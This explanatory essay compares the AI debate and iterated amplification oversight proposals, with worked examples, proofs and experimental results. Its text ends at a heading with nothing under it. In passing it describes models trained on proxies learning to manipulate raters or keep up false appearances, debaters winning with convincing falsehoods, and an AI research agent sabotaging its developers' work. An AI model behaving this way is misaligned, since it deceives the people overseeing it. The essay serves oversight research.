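# How AI safety via debate relates to iterated amplification and recursive decomposition

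## Two ways to supervise work that people cannot check

Debate and iterated amplification are two proposals for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for their answers before a human judge, and the one the judge picks gets the reward. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, puts those to copies of the AI system and combines the answers. Developers then train the system on the result and repeat the process, which is why it is called "iterated". Researchers at OpenAI published papers on both proposals in 2018, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers. Both proposals use recursive decomposition, a standard technique in computer science that breaks a problem into smaller problems of the same kind until each is easy to solve.

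*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) calls debate and amplification approximately equivalent, but in the same section calls the equivalence "far from exact". Both remarks are defensible. To see which parts of the equivalence hold, we need some background on what each procedure does.

### When the judge can no longer judge

A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, which is the labels, scores or rewards that reflect how well it did on each example. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can determine who won. For labelling images or driving a car, a person can show the system what to do or rate what it did. But some tasks are what they called "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system or managing the security of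 a large computer network. One person cannot do these tasks, or understand enough of the situation to judge whether they were done well. Results do come in eventually (economic policy can be judged by growth over several years), but too slowly for a learning algorithm that needs feedback on every example.

Instead, developers usually measure something that correlates with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of measuring user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system trained hard enough on that measure may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

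Direct human ratings have the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare a model's outputs and the developers train the model towards the preferred ones. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one that looks correct, both earn the same reward, and training does not favour the correct one. If the wrong answer looks better, training favours it. Hiring more raters does not help if they all miss the same error.

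Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. The easiest are tasks a person can do, which a model can learn to imitate. Next are tasks a person cannot do but can recognise, such as a robot doing a backflip. Harder still are tasks whose answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, although the person would accept a flaw once somebody pointed it out. The criticism may itself contain a mistake that somebody else has to point out. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify all of it, but a person shown a few suspect lines can quickly judge whether they defeat the contract's purpose. Someone still has to find those lines, and debate and amplification both give that work to the AI system being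 trained. Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, treats this as the key idea behind both methods.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues lay out the simplest version as a game in five steps.

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may coincide.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
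5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge works from a plain instruction, roughly to pick whichever agent said the most useful true thing.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday destination. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. A judge who stopped here would side with Alice, and would also be too hasty, because Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii partway through, because that would amount to conceding, since Bali was already enough to beat Alaska.

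The model trains by repeatedly debating copies of itself, and the reward pushes it towards whatever wins. Having people judge every debate would be too expensive, so the plan is to train a second model to predict the judge's verdicts and let it score most debates. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without holding a debate. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described two more careful options. The system can run, say, 1,000 debates on the question to get more evidence about which answer holds up, or the user can judge a few of them.

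The debate game is therefore mainly a way to shape what the model says first. Beth Barnes, an OpenAI researcher who had studied debates between people, stressed in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a single transcript is weak evidence. A win supports the winning answer only if the loser was competent and raised the relevant criticisms.

Debate depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state outright, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds for human judges, a debater does best to open with a true answer, because a strong opponent will defeat a false one. They treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and it remains one.

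### Amplification

In amplification, a person works with several copies of a model, and there is no opponent. Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for the person, $X$ for the model, and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the team. When the team receives a question $Q$, $H$ asks a subquestion that would help, $X$ answers it, and $H$ asks another, which the first answer may prompt. After a fixed number of subquestions, $H$ writes an answer $A$ to $Q$. The developers then train $X$ on the pair $(Q, A)$ so that next time it produces $A$ directly, without the slower process of asking subquestions. The teamwork is the amplification step, and the training is called distillation.

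At first $X$ answers at random, so its answers don help $H$. But $H$ can answer some simple questions alone, and $X$ learns to answer those. Once $X$ is reliable on simple questions, $H$ can answer slightly harder ones by splitting them into simple pieces for $X$, and $X$ learns to answer these too. As this repeats, $H$ and $X$ together can answer slightly harder questions than $X$ can alone, and $X$ keeps learning from their answers.

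To explain why the team should be ahead, Harth asks readers to imagine having a slightly dumber copy of themselves that runs 10,000 times as fast. They could delegate every subquestion that did not need their full intellect, and so get through far more thinking than they could alone. On this picture, each distillation loses some competence, because the model is an imperfect copy of the team, and each amplification gains some. The procedure keeps improving the model only if the gain outweighs the loss in every round. Distillation also has to preserve honesty, so that an honest team yields an honest model. Harth says that the performance levels in the guide are made up for illustration, and that continued improvement to superhuman ability is conceivable but "by no means obvious".

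A similar loop already works in board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero uses search to play better than its neural network could alone, then trains the network on the results of the search. Christiano and colleagues point out that the rules of Go determine who won, whereas amplification has no external measure of success. The only standard for a good answer is how $H$ splits questions and combines subanswers, so a person has to stay in the process. This is also a weakness, because if $H$ has a systematic blind spot, nothing outside the loop corrects it.

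Because human time is scarce here too, Christiano and colleagues train a model, $H'$, to imitate the person's decisions, and use it to generate most of the training data. Irving and colleagues describe the same set-up with three roles. The answerer answers questions, the questioner breaks a question into subquestions, and the checker uses the question, the subquestions and their answers to produce the final answer. In the amplification paper, $H'$ is both questioner and checker. The debate paper separates these roles so that the questioner can be trained differently. In both descriptions, only the answerer is needed once training ends.

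The simplest way for the model to learn from the team is supervised copying, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* tests. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this "imitative amplification". But Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications developers would instead use the team to define a reward, then train the model to maximise it. Amplification can therefore use reinforcement learning, as debate does, so the two differ less in training method than they first appear to.

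### HCH, the limit of the loop

The first trained model imitates a person working alone. The second imitates a person who can consult copies of the first, so it approximates a tree of people two levels deep. Each further round of the loop adds a level. If every imitation were perfect and the rounds never ended, the result would be an unbounded tree of people, each answering one question with help from the people below them. This tree is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

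Barnes used the holiday example again to explain amplification to Filan. Someone deciding where to go could ask one copy of themselves to look up flight prices, another to compare climates and a third to read the travel restrictions, and each of those copies could consult more copies. The reason to trust the answer is that everyone in this tree of copies is trying to give a good one, though Barnes presented this only as a claim. The approach also assumes that hard questions can be split up this way, which is the factored cognition hypothesis.

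Nobody proposes to build HCH itself. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving explains its purpose by saying that alignment researchers want systems to act on what a person would conclude after thinking about a question for a very long time, though no single person can think for that long. HCH makes this idea definite enough to approximate by describing it as a tree of short tasks. Harth notes that an HCH tree could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but a model trained by amplification could not, because distillation has to compress the tree's work into a fast model and some work cannot be compressed that way. Showing that HCH would answer a question correctly therefore does not establish that the trained model would.

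### Decomposition without the training

Recursive decomposition and amplification are easy to confuse. Decomposition is a way of computing an answer, and amplification is a way of training a model on data that decomposition produces.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy tasks, one of which involves permutations. A permutation here is a rule that sends each of 64 numbers to one of the 64, with no two going to the same place, and the task is to find where a number ends up after up to 64 applications of the rule. A natural recursive method is to halve the problem. For 64 applications, the program finds where the number lands after 32, then where that result lands after 32 more, and halves each of those steps again until only single look-ups remain. This makes a decomposition tree with 63 splits and 64 look-ups at the bottom, and the program works through the whole tree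 each time it answers such a question.

Amplification with the same halving rule would use one split. The model answers both 32-step questions directly, from what it learned in earlier rounds, and the combined result becomes the training target for the 64-step question. After training, the model answers that question in a single pass. The full tree is never written out, and Christiano and colleagues say that even the part that existed "is discarded as an artifact of training". They add that the trained model may solve the task quite differently, using heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage because solving interesting problems piece by piece can be much less efficient. Running the decomposition directly was not an efficient method for any of their five tasks.

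The drawback is that the final model may not follow the procedure a person approved, even if they approved each split. For the same reason, if people fail to solve a problem by splitting it all the way down, that is direct evidence against recursive decomposition but only indirect evidence against a model that learned from single splits.

Debate is similar. The game has a tree of possible arguments, but the agents need not have that structure internally, just as AlphaZero's network does not look like the game tree of Go.

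### Where debate came from

Debate resembles amplification because one led to the other. Irving and colleagues report that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", and Irving later told the Future of Life Institute how it happened. He had been discussing amplification with Christiano and worried that splitting tasks into so many parts would be too inefficient to compete with unsafe methods. He had also been considering a different fix, in which one model answers, a second explains the answer, a third explains the explanation, and so on. For a long time, this seemed to him only to add complications. His view changed after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which got much of its strength from searching through moves during training. Irving saw that if the second model instead looked for flaws in the answer, and the third for flaws in the second's criticism, the series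 became a two-player zero-sum game, which machine learning was evidently good at.

Irving calls debate a version of amplification. Christiano and colleagues instead describe it as another possible approach that shares amplification's recursive structure. They see the largest conceptual difference in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers them with no stake in the outcome, while in debate, a debater whose training rewards defending one side does.

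### Where the two proposals stand now

Debate and iterated amplification no longer get equal attention. Google DeepMind groups both under "amplified oversight", which Shah and colleagues define as aiming for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains that this term replaced "scalable oversight" because the older one can also mean overseeing a large number of inputs. Debate is the prototypical method, and Shah and colleagues planned to work on it most heavily, because its theory lets them study oversight before superhuman systems exist and because current language models can already take part in experiments. They give iterated amplification a few sentences under "other recursive AI assistance". The plan seems to have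 held. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar write that most of the oversight team's effort goes into unpublished experiments on various kinds of debate, and they do not mention iterated amplification. The UK AI Security Institute has also chosen debate. Its researchers Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a structured argument that an AI research agent inside an AI company would not sabotage the company's work. The argument requires that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting tolerates some errors. Buhl and colleagues say that open research problems must be solved before anyone could rely on it.

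## Evaluating a whole tree or one disputed path

Debate and amplification can work on the same decomposition tree, but they differ in how much of it anybody looks at. In an online comment, Irving described both as ways of speeding up the evaluation of a very large computation. Somebody with unlimited time could work through every branch, which is roughly what HCH does. A debate follows one path and leaves the rest of the tree unchecked, so it needs an argument for why one path is enough.

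### Counting primes with a tree

A decomposition tree splits a question into subquestions, and those into further subquestions, down to the leaves, which are questions a person can check directly. The branching factor $q$ is the number of subquestions under each question, and the depth $d$ is the number of levels below the top question. If every question splits into $q$ subquestions, the tree has $q^d$ leaves. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, also require an agreed rule that turns correct answers to the subquestions into the correct answer to the question above them.

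Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 16. The answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). A person can split the range 0–15 into 0–7 and 8–15 and keep halving until every piece is a single number, which is easy to check. Adding the counts from two halves gives the count for the range they came from. The resulting tree of questions has branching factor 2 and depth 4, with 16 leaves and 15 questions above them, or 31 nodes in all.

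Amplification, carried out in full, visits all 31 nodes. Sixteen copies each check one number and pass up a 1 for a prime or a 0 otherwise. The copies above them add pairs of results. The copy in charge of 8–15 receives a 1 from 8–11 and a 1 from 12–15 and reports 2, the other half reports 4, and the person at the top adds these to get 6. In training, as with the permutation task, nobody writes out the whole tree. The final answer depends on every node, so one missed prime makes the total wrong unless another mistake cancels it.

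### The same count as a debate

Now suppose a liar claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are only 6. The liar must divide the 7 between the two halves of the range, so the count for at least one half is too high. The challenger disputes that half, and the liar must then split it in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Liar's counts for its two halves | True counts | Half the challenger disputes |
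|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15, claimed to hold 7 | 0–7: 4, 8–15: 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15, claimed to hold 3 | 8–11: 1, 12–15: 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15, claimed to hold 2 | 12–13: 1, 14–15: 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15, claimed to hold 1 | 14: 0, 15: 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four splits, the liar has committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, so the liar loses. The judge has done only four additions and one check, and may not know whether other numbers, such as 11, are prime.

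The liar could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but the path would still end at a number that is not prime. A liar who claimed there were only 5 primes would have to leave out a real one, and the path would end at, say, 13, which the liar would have to insist is not prime. Lying about both halves does not help either, because the challenger can then pursue either half.

For the $2^{20}$ numbers from 0 to 1,048,575, the full tree has 2,097,151 nodes, while the debate takes 20 splits and one check. Doubling the range doubles the tree but adds only one split to the debate. Irving and colleagues introduced prime counting as an example for this reason. In their version the range has $2^n$ numbers, and the best direct method they knew of takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. Only the judge saves work, since the debaters still need to know the right count for any stretch of numbers that comes up.

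*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge could not read much less, measured in bits (yes-or-no symbols). If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a million inputs. This is because a judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can only make use of about $2^\ell$ different places. The paper also describes a debate that nearly reaches this minimum. The question must be a yes-or-no calculation built from AND and OR operations, and the debaters take turns choosing the path from the output down to a single input. The judge reads one bit per level and then the input itself, so a balanced calculation over $2^{20}$ inputs takes 21 bits. A judge of prime counts reads more because the claims are whole numbers, but the path is equally long.

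Barnes pointed out to Filan that evaluating a whole 30-node tree in an experiment with people takes 30 different participants, because none of them is supposed to know the whole context. A debate over the same tree needs two debaters and a judge.

### Why one path can stand for the tree

A claim is false if its stated count differs from the true one. We can prove by induction on the depth of the tree that if the liar starts with a false claim about a range, the challenger can always force them to defend a false claim about a single number.

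At depth 0 the range already is a single number, so the judge checks it and the liar loses. Now suppose that the result holds for every tree of depth $d-1$, and that the liar makes a false claim $c$ about a range of depth $d$ whose true count is $t$. The liar has to give counts $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the two halves, whose true counts are $t_1$ and $t_2$. If $c_1 + c_2$ does not equal $c$, the judge can see this and the liar loses immediately. If it does equal $c$, the two counts cannot both be right, because then

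$$c = c_1 + c_2 = t_1 + t_2 = t,$$

and the original claim would have been true. So at least one half carries a false claim, and that half has depth $d-1$. The challenger disputes it, and the result for depth $d-1$ does the rest.

An honest debater states the true count for every range, so whichever half the challenger picks, the path ends at a true claim about a single number, and the challenger cannot win. Two debaters who both play well therefore have no reason to open with any answer other than 6.

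Li and colleagues prove the same step for any number of parts and any agreed rule for combining them, not just for adding two parts. If the answers to all the parts were true, the rule would give the true answer for the whole, so when the answer for the whole is false, the answer to at least one part must be false too.

Barnes's warning about single transcripts also applies here. Suppose an honest debater claims the total is 6, and the path ends with the judge confirming that 13 is prime. This supports the total only if the challenger was good enough to have found a false claim elsewhere if there were one. Barnes describes one debater as having the tree in their head and the other as searching it for a flawed leaf, so if the search ends at a sound leaf, the judge can trust the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play one game of Go. The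 amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

Barnes also distinguished the tree of claims that support an answer (the 31 nodes) from the tree of everything the debaters might say. The second tree is much bigger because a liar can invent any counts at every split. The induction covers every debate in that tree because it gives the challenger a reply to every possible set of false counts.

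### What has to hold for the argument to work

The judge must be able to check more than the arithmetic in each combining step. Suppose the liar splits the range into 0–7 and 7–15. The first part contains four primes and the second contains three (7, 11 and 13), which add up to 7. Both counts and the sum are correct, but the total is false because the liar has counted 7 twice. A challenger who could dispute only one of the counts would find no error in either. The judge has to notice that the parts overlap, and Li and colleagues therefore make a debater lose immediately for proposing a split that fails the agreed rule.

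The check is trivial for prime numbers. Irving and colleagues thought that focusing on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple rule such as addition, but they were not sure that it works in general. Many real arguments rest on several pieces of weak evidence. They suggested making debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

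The judge also has to accept that a debater loses if even one part of their argument is false. People usually judge debates differently, and mark a speaker down for leaving an opponent's points unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that if a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, the judge may still believe the first after the opponent shows that the second was misleading.

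The challenger has to know which part is false. If the liar hides one false leaf among $2^{20}$, a challenger who picks halves at random has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of reaching it. Li and colleagues note that the 2018 theory assumes the challenger can identify the false part. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes obfuscated arguments, in which real debaters may be unable to do this.

Finally, the liar's claims have to stay fixed once made. Suppose the overlapping split were phrased more loosely, with the liar claiming that there are four primes "between 0 and 7" and three "between 7 and 15". The liar could then say that 7 belongs to whichever range the challenger disputes. The liar couldn't defend both counts at once, but a debate that follows one path tests only one of them.

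Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, addressed this with cross-examination, a rule from their work at OpenAI in late 2019. A debater may question an earlier copy of the opponent, which does not know which claim has since been challenged. Here the challenger would ask whether each range includes 7. If the copy says that both do, the overlap is revealed. If it says that only one does, the count for the other range is false.

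### How much commitment is worth

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment without language to measure the effect of fixing claims in advance. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen six, or four in a harder version. A debater could not lie about a pixel but could choose pixels that misled the judge.

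The researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and left it unchanged during the debates. Instead of training the debaters, they used a search program that picked each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge, so the debaters played close to optimally.

With commitment, the liar had to name its wrong digit before any pixels were revealed, and the judge compared only the two named digits. The researchers ran games for all nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. Without commitment, the liar won if the judge finally favoured any wrong digit, so it could wait to see which wrong digit best fit the revealed pixels.

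| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, no commitment | Honest debater wins, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Making the liar commit to a digit in advance raised the honest debater's win rate by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. The liar could choose from the same nine wrong digits in both versions, but with commitment it had to choose before the game began. Irving and colleagues averaged the committed games over three runs of the search to reduce the advantage the liar gets from taking its best result out of nine noisy ones. Without the averaging, the honest win rates were 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four, so averaging explains very little of the gap.

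The effect of move order also fits this explanation. Whoever moves second can react to the other's pixels. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when moving second but only 51.0% when moving first. Order mattered much less when the liar had to commit to a digit, with the honest debater winning 86.7% of games when moving second and 83.8% when moving first.

This is fairly good evidence that commitment matters, but weak evidence for the path argument as a whole, since the game has no subclaims to split and the debaters cannot state anything false about the image. Most of the lies that still worked passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke. Irving and colleagues suspected that this rule was the cause, because an honest debater who saw what was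 wrong with the lie could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

### Simulations with random steps

Halving also works for processes that don't look like trees. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of an $n$-step simulation. Alice states the result after $n/2$ steps and after $n$, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) similarly treats any computation of $T$ steps as a decomposition tree with branching factor 2 and depth $\log T$. A simulation of about a million steps therefore needs 20 splits, as the prime count did.

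Irving and colleagues pointed out that this fails if the steps are random. Imagine a marker that starts at 0 and moves one place left or right on each toss of a fair coin. Asked where it would typically be after 20 tosses, a liar answers 20 places to the right. Asked for the midpoint, the liar says 10 places to the right after 10 tosses. Whichever half the challenger disputes, the liar claims that every toss in it moved the marker right. The judge eventually checks one step, perhaps the move from 12 to 13, and accepts it because a fair coin moves the marker right half the time. The liar wins, although the chance of 20 such tosses in a row is one in 1,048,576 and nearly three quarters of all runs end within 4 places of the start.

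The induction fails here because the overall claim can be false even when none of its parts is. Every step was possible, so the run was possible too. But the question was about a typical run, and the judge cannot tell whether a run is typical by looking at one step.

Amplification does not have this problem in the same form, because the copy that simulates the first 10 tosses has no stake in where the marker ends up.

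Irving and colleagues considered several repairs but were not satisfied with any of them, and they left the problem open. The question could fix the random numbers in advance, which makes every step deterministic, but they doubted that realistic systems could learn to predict the result, especially in a chaotic environment. An honest debater could point to a statistic that looks wrong, such as the share of moves to the right, but they did not believe a suitable one always exists. The honest debater could also present a second plausible run with a very different outcome, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a reasonable run.

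Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found a protocol that works under an extra condition. At each step, Alice states the probability of the next outcome, and each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to decide the outcome. If either debater picks their number at random, the result is random, so Alice can no longer choose 20 moves to the right. She could still misstate the probability, say by claiming that the coin comes up "right" nine times in ten. Bob can then stop the debate, and the judge samples that step repeatedly to check whether her figure is close enough.

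The extra condition is needed because a misstatement too small for the judge to detect can still matter when it occurs at every step. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors require that if no single judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K$ times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with $K^2$, so the method saves work only when $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$. A contract that is sound only if all 1,000 of its clauses are sound would be a bad case. If each clause's chance of being sound fell from 100% to 99.9%, the change would be very hard to notice in any one clause, but the chance that the whole contract is sound would fall to about 37%.

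## Making the questioner an adversary: how one procedure turns into the other

In the prime-counting debate, the challenger only chose which half of the range to examine next. The questioner in amplification does much the same job when it decides which subquestions the answerer will face. Irving and colleagues base their "approximate equivalence" on this resemblance, arguing that changing how the questioner learns would bring amplification very close to debate.

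### Matching the roles

| Job | In amplification | In debate |
|---|---|---|
| Give an answer | Answerer | One debater |
| Choose which part of the problem to examine | Questioner | The other debater |
| Decide, given what the others have said | Checker | Judge |

The answerer in amplification and the debater in debate are both the strong model that developers ultimately want to use. The checker in amplification and the judge in debate are each a person, or a model that imitates one. The questioner matches a debater less closely, because it learns by copying subquestions that people wrote, while a debater learns by trying to beat its opponent. Irving and colleagues describe debate as two powerful agents playing against each other to explain things to a person, and amplification as one powerful agent with two stand-ins for people.

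Suppose the answerer says there are 7 primes below 16. A questioner that copies people will halve the range and ask for the count in each half, because that is what people did in its training examples. It would do the same if the answerer had correctly said 6. Nothing in its training makes it favour the half that contains the mistake.

Irving and colleagues propose to change that by training the questioner adversarially, rewarding it for helping the checker find inconsistencies in the answerer's answers. This questioner would follow the challenger's path down to the claim that 15 is prime. The answerer does well when the checker finds nothing wrong, so the two now have opposite goals and can train through self-play.

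Making the questioner an adversary also changes the checker's job. In ordinary amplification, the checker writes the answer that the answerer learns to copy. But an adversarial questioner needs something to attack, so the answerer has to give its own answer first and the checker then judges it, as in a debate.

Developers could also make debate more like amplification by training debaters partly on statements that people wrote, which adds human demonstrations to reinforcement learning. A debater trained only on such statements would imitate a person arguing, much as the ordinary questioner imitates a person asking questions.

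A questioner that copies people can only ask what people would think of asking. Harth points out that there may be a good way to split a question that the person is not smart enough to find, and sees this as a motivation for debate, where the person at most has to recognise whether a split is valid. Making the questioner an adversary, however, gives amplification more of debate's risk that models learn to persuade people of false things. Barnes told Filan that this was definitely a problem for debate. She thought it could affect amplification too, but that amplification had a better chance of avoiding it by luck.

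### One verdict per game, or one per step

Irving and colleagues give two reasons why the equivalence is inexact. Debate gives feedback on the whole game while amplification gives it at each step, and debate uses reinforcement learning while the easiest versions of amplification use supervised learning. They add that developers could adjust either feature in either direction.

The liar in the prime debate lost because 15 is not prime. That loss counted against everything the liar had said, including the true claim that there are four primes between 0 and 7. Training needs many games to separate the statements that cause losses from those that only appeared in lost debates. Working through the full tree by amplification would instead give a separate target for each of the 31 questions, so the answerer could learn the right count for 0–7 whatever happened elsewhere in the tree. In Harth's picture,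 amplification trains on local slices of the tree, each a question with the subquestions directly below it, while debate trains on a path that runs to the bottom.

Irving and colleagues also describe a version of debate with feedback at each step, in which a new pair of agents makes the statements at every turn and the judge picks a winner from each pair. The seventh Alice has no reason to defend a lie that the second Alice told, because her reward does not depend on it. This makes her more like a copy in amplification, which has no stake in the final answer.

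The judge must now decide whether a statement in the middle of a debate was good, which can be difficult. An amateur who can tell who won a game of Go may still not know which moves were mistakes. Games with more than two players are also harder to solve in theory, and the most impressive self-play results at the time came from two-player zero-sum games. Irving and colleagues still thought this version might be stronger than ordinary debate if someone could solve these problems. It can reproduce any two-player debate by giving every Alice the same score, but they knew of no natural way for two-player debate to reproduce this version.

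### Amplification with reinforcement learning

Amplification comes closer to debate when it uses reinforcement learning. In a 2018 forum discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano said that he expected to combine this with imitation in the long run. He described the reinforcement-learning part like this:

1. The model produces two answers to a question.
2. A person decides which is better, and the model learns to produce answers that people are likely to prefer.
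3. To make that decision, the person asks the model subquestions.

So a person picks between two rival answers after hearing more from the model. Christiano called this "very similar to debate". The most salient difference he saw was how the model is rewarded for a subanswer. In amplification, the person evaluates a subanswer as though the subquestion had been the original question. In debate, a subanswer has to support one of the original answers, or at least fit the story that goes with it.

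Suppose that expedited passports take six weeks, and the traveller leaves in three. In amplification, the model answers "How long does the expedited service take?" as a separate question. It does best by giving the answer that would win if nothing else had been asked, which should be "six weeks" if the person can check it. In debate, Bob is defending Bali, and "six weeks" loses him the game, so he has a reason to say "two weeks" and hope that Alice cannot show otherwise. Debate relies on Alice to expose the false answer. Amplification removes the motive to give it, but relies on the person evaluating the passport question well, with the help of further subquestions.

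Christiano considered the other differences incidental. One is that the person asks the questions in amplification, while the debaters decide what to raise in debate. But the person can always ask the model, "What subquestion should I ask next?", and the model then steers the process much as a debater would.

Wei Dai, a programmer known for work in cryptography, asked in the same thread what reinforcement learning would add to amplification. Christiano's answer was mostly about the weakness of imitation. Copying an expert's behaviour exactly is generally much harder than doing the expert's task, and a model that can copy only approximately may lose whatever made the original good. A robot that roughly imitates someone picking up a glass won't necessarily end up holding it, whereas a reward for picking up the glass at least measures whether the robot succeeds. Amplification always faces the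 problem of inexact imitation, because the model is trained to match a team more capable than itself.

The only reason he saw to avoid reinforcement learning was that the overseer might not understand enough of what the model was doing to reward it suitably. He thought alignment researchers had to solve this problem anyway, so he saw no advantage in leaving reinforcement learning out.

Irving took a similar view in a comment that Wei Dai posted for him. He thought amplification seemed less adversarial because it was pure supervised learning, but neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on that. Anyone who relies on supervised learning for safety, he wrote, cannot also claim that amplification has "no bad global minima", meaning that every model that scores perfectly in training is a good one. They have to count on training not finding the bad ones.

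Christiano did value debate's way of choosing which subquestions to train on, because a debater can steer towards a hidden error that amplification might never reach. He said that this had been his main argument for debate in 2015. The adversarial questioner chooses subquestions in the same way.

The thread contains one more way to combine the procedures. Wei Dai objected to the suggestion that debaters state their confidence in each piece of weak evidence, because even a well-calibrated Alice will be overconfident about half the time. Bob can pick half of her points, spend twice as long thinking about each, and attack the one where she turns out to be most overconfident. This would put answers that need many weak arguments at a disadvantage. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism within debate could fix this, but he also suspected that it would be a good idea to train a model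 to predict how a debate on each subquestion would end, "as in amplification". A judge could then use predictions for all of Alice's points instead of relying on the one Bob picked.

### Choosing among 1,024 destinations

One apparent advantage of debate, according to Irving and colleagues, is that it can settle some questions with a much shallower tree. They explained this with the holiday question. Suppose there are 1,024 possible destinations, and a person can reliably say which of any two is better.

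Amplification can split the list into two lists of 512, find the best destination in each and compare the two winners. Each list of 512 splits in the same way, down to single destinations. The tree has ten levels, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and contains 1,023 comparisons. In training, the model has to learn to handle lists of two before it can help with lists of four, then eight, and so on through ten stages.

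In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge compares them. If Alice's choice is not the best, Bob can name a better one and win, so her only safe choice is the best destination on the list. Doubling the list to 2,048 destinations adds a level to the amplification tree, but the debate still needs only two statements.

The debate can be this short because Bob does the searching. He has to find the right rival among 1,023 places, and the judge never hears about the other 1,022. The debate will need more statements if the judge can't compare two places reliably, as when Bali looks better until somebody mentions the passport, but those statements will still concern only the two places.

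A human questioner could try the same shortcut by asking whether some other place is better than Alaska, but would have trouble knowing which place to ask about. Choosing places at random easily catches a poor answer but rarely catches one that is nearly right. If Alaska is the second-best destination, only one of its 1,023 rivals is better, and ten random tries have about a 1% chance of including it. If half of the rivals are better, ten random tries will miss all of them only about once in a thousand times.

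This is what Irving and colleagues mean when they say that debate still works even if useful subquestions are "superhumanly difficult" for a person to generate. Debate assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and ordinary amplification similarly assumes that it is harder to lie than to question a lie. But in amplification a human asks the questions, whereas in debate the refuting is done by a model that may be far better at finding flaws.

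The advantage disappears once the questioner is an adversary. If the answerer says "Alaska", the questioner is rewarded for finding a better destination, so it learns to ask, "Is Bali better?" The checker then only has to compare the two. The question proposes the same alternative as Bob's opening statement in the debate, and the tree is as shallow as the debate.

Debate is not always this shallow. Naming one better destination refutes the claim that Alaska is best, but the average price of 1,024 hotels depends on every bill, so no single bill can refute a claim about it. The natural way to debate an average is to halve the list repeatedly, as in the prime count, which reaches a single hotel after ten splits. Irving and colleagues point out that even simple statistics require this depth, and that the debaters must also be able to specify each subset in a way the judge can understand. Debate's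 advantage over ordinary amplification is therefore large when one well-chosen counterexample settles the matter, but it can disappear when the answer depends on combining all the items.

In practice, Irving wrote in the forum thread, it was too early to distinguish the two methods.

### Can amplification break a cryptosystem?

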